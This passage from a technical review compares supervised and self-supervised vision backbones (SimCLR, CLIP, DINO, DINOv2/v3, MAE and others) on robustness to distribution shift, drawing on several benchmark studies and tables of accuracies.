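| Task | SimCLR, 100,000 images | SimCLR, 2 million | CLIP, 100,000 images | CLIP, 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
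| Caltech-101 (everyday objects) | 70.7 | 69.0 | 67.7 | 84.8 |
| Car models | 33.3 | 27.5 | 29.8 | 42.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.1 | 56.4 | 59.7 | 67.8 |

With twenty times as many pretraining images, CLIP improved by 8 to 17 points on ordinary transfer tests, while SimCLR got slightly worse. These tests do not measure robustness, but they show that the effect of more data can depend on the objective, which a comparison at one dataset size would miss. Captions may train CLIP to make distinctions that SimCLR's objective does not require.

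*SLIP* (2021) added SimCLR's loss to CLIP's and trained on YFCC-15M. This raised accuracy on ImageNet from 37.6% to 42.8%, without any training on ImageNet. Using MoCo v3, BYOL or BEiT instead of SimCLR also improved on CLIP, but by less, and BEiT helped least. Again, the tests used ordinary images, so the ranking may not hold for shifted ones.

### Supervised and label-free backbones at equal data size

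The largest direct comparison of released backbones is *Battle of the Backbones*, for which Goldblum, Souri and colleagues carried out more than 1,500 training runs. The best backbone overall was a supervised ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet-21k. They attribute supervised backbones' lead to larger pretraining datasets, and report that label-free backbones are better at classification when the datasets are similar in size, both on ordinary images and under distribution shift.

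Their results on shifted images can be used to check this. All figures in the table are accuracies in per cent. For VisDA, the networks were trained on computer renderings of 12 kinds of object and tested on real photographs.

| Backbone and pretraining | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, supervised | 79.2 | 14.9 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 66.5 | 63.6 |
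| ViT-B, DINO | 83.4 | 35.3 | 36.5 | 49.2 | 72.7 | 60.0 |
| ViT-B, MAE | 83.4 | 36.2 | 34.8 | 48.8 | 73.5 | 48.9 |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 80.4 | 10.0 | 29.6 | 40.3 | 68.8 | 47.8 |
| ResNet-50, VICReg | 78.8 | 10.3 | 28.6 | 40.0 | 67.6 | 44.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B, supervised | 83.9 | 41.9 | 37.3 | 51.1 | 74.1 | 71.1 |
| ViT-B, supervised, ImageNet-21k | 84.5 | 43.2 | 43.2 | 56.8 | 74.0 | 65.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B, supervised, ImageNet-21k | 85.9 | 60.8 | 48.9 | 62.5 | 77.0 | 75.0 |

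The models in the first six rows used ImageNet-1k. VICReg is a label-free method that matches views of the same image and keeps the features varied to prevent collapse. The table omits MoCo v3 and CLIP because some of their published scores look wrong. For example, MoCo v3 scores 34.9% on ImageNet-R in this benchmark but 48.4% in Bachmann and colleagues' tests.

Among the ViT-Bs pretrained on ImageNet-1k, DINO and MAE beat the supervised network on all four ImageNet variants, by 11 points on ImageNet-R. But that supervised network has only 79.2% clean accuracy. The label-free networks benefited from heavy augmentation during fine-tuning, and He and colleagues' stronger supervised ViT-B scored 49.4% on ImageNet-R, level with DINO and MAE here. Most of the ImageNet-R gap therefore seems to come from the supervised training recipe again.

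The other results are consistent with this. For ResNet-50, supervised training and VICReg score within about a point of each other on every ImageNet variant, with supervised training slightly ahead on three of the four. The supervised ConvNeXt-B, pretrained on ImageNet-1k alone, beats both label-free transformers on every test. Because its architecture differs from theirs, this comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss, but it does show that robustness doesn't require giving up labels.

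On VisDA, the supervised ViT-B beats DINO by 3.6 points and MAE by nearly 15. This reversal is hard to trust because Goldblum and colleagues used a single learning rate and ten epochs for all the networks. A ResNet-50 pretrained with CLIP scored 22.0%, the same as one that started from random weights, so fine-tuning seems to have destroyed its pretrained features. The same settings could have hurt MAE. In another experiment, they trained a car detector on images from a video game and tested it on real streets. A supervised ResNet-50 beat VICReg there too, with an average precision of 46.5 against 44.4, and 52.4 against 49.8 when the backbone was frozen.

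Extra labelled data makes a much larger difference than the objective. For ConvNeXt-B, pretraining on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k adds two points on clean images, 11.5 on ImageNet-R, 11.6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 18.9 on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues found almost no such gain on ImageNet-R for a ResNet-50, so a network may need enough capacity, or a better training recipe, to benefit. ImageNet-21k also has finer labels, but judging by the camera-trap results, these probably explain only part of the gain.

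### DINOv2 and DINOv3

DINOv2 and its 2025 successor, DINOv3, are among the most widely used backbones trained without labels, and both have been tested on shifted images. Their scores cannot isolate the effect of the objective, because too much changed at once between DINO and DINOv2. The pretraining set grew from 1.28 million images to 142 million, and the loss gained a masked term. The largest DINOv2 network has 1.1 billion weights and was pretrained for 635,000 steps with 3,072 images per step.

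Tamim, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Geometry Shapes Cache-Based CLIP Adaptation*, compared 16 frozen backbones in an unusual way. Instead of training a classifier on each, they used it to look up similar images for CLIP:

1. A frozen CLIP model guesses the class of each test image as it arrives.
2. The program stores up to eight images per class, favouring those on which CLIP is confident, together with CLIP's guesses.
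3. For a new image, the backbone under test measures its similarity to the stored ones.
4. Similar images add evidence for their guessed classes, and the program combines this evidence with CLIP's own scores.

If uᵢ is the cosine similarity between the new image and stored image i, the evidence for class c is

L_c = 2 Σᵢ exp(−5(1 − uᵢ))

where the sum covers the stored images with the guess c. A stored image with a similarity of 0.9 adds 1.21, and one with a similarity of 0.3 adds only 0.06. The program then picks the class with the highest b_c + wL_c, where b_c is CLIP's score and w a fixed weight.

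CLIP's predictions and the stored images are the same in every run, so any difference in accuracy comes from the similarities the backbone computes. The table shows how many points the lookup adds to CLIP's accuracy. "Purity" is the percentage of an image's ten nearest neighbours that belong to its true class.

| Backbone | Purity on ImageNet-A | Gain on ImageNet-A | Gain on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
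| DINO | 16.8 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| DINOv2, small | 26.1 | 1.24 | 0.35 |
| DINOv2, base | 48.9 | 10.27 | 2.12 |
| DINOv2, large | 67.3 | 19.36 | 3.19 |
| DINOv3, base | 44.6 | 6.49 | 0.78 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 35.0 | 4.43 | 3.48 |
| Supervised, DeiT3 ViT-B/16 | 46.1 | 8.01 | 5.06 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 29.7 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| MAE ViT-B/16 | 3.2 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

These gains were measured with the weight w that worked best for each backbone on the test images. Because w = 0 was allowed, no gain can be negative. When Tamim and colleagues instead chose w on ImageNet-V2 and applied it to ImageNet-A, DINOv2's gains were nearly as large, at 9.7 points for the base model and 19.2 for the large one.

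DINO adds almost nothing on ImageNet-A, while the base-size DINOv2 adds ten points. Both learn by self-distillation, so a backbone's family doesn't reliably predict how much it helps under distribution shift. DINOv2's larger dataset is a likely reason for the difference, but it cannot be enough by itself, because the small DINOv2 adds only 1.2 points. Going from the small to the large DINOv2 makes more difference than going from DINO to the base-size DINOv2. The newer DINOv3 also does worse than DINOv2 at base size.

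Supervised pretraining does well on this test. DeiT3 beats DINOv3 on both datasets and gives the largest gain on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs closely resemble the ones supervised networks are trained to sort into the same classes. MAE's failure is less informative because the test uses frozen features.

### Matching the data for newer objectives

A fair comparison of DINOv2's objective with others would train a model with each objective on the same images. Englert and Dubbelman (2026) did this on a modest scale in *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources*. They trained ViT-B/16 encoders for 80,000 steps each on frames from Kinetics-700, a collection of videos of human actions. They then froze the encoders and trained a small classifier on ImageNet.

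| Objective | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| DINOv2-style self-distillation with masking | 62.2% |
| I-JEPA (predicts features of hidden blocks) | 48.3% |
| MAE (predicts hidden pixels) | 42.7% |
| Diffusion (removes noise from images) | 25.0% |
| DINOv2-style plus MAE | 62.8% |

DINOv2's objective leads by a wide margin even without its large dataset, so data alone does not explain its success on ordinary images. However, the short schedule and frozen encoders put MAE at a disadvantage, and the runs did not use equal amounts of computation. Englert and Dubbelman did not test the encoders on corrupted images, renditions or new domains. Adding those tests would take little compute, as each pretraining run took only 144 to 224 GPU-hours, compared with about 22,000 for the original DINOv2.
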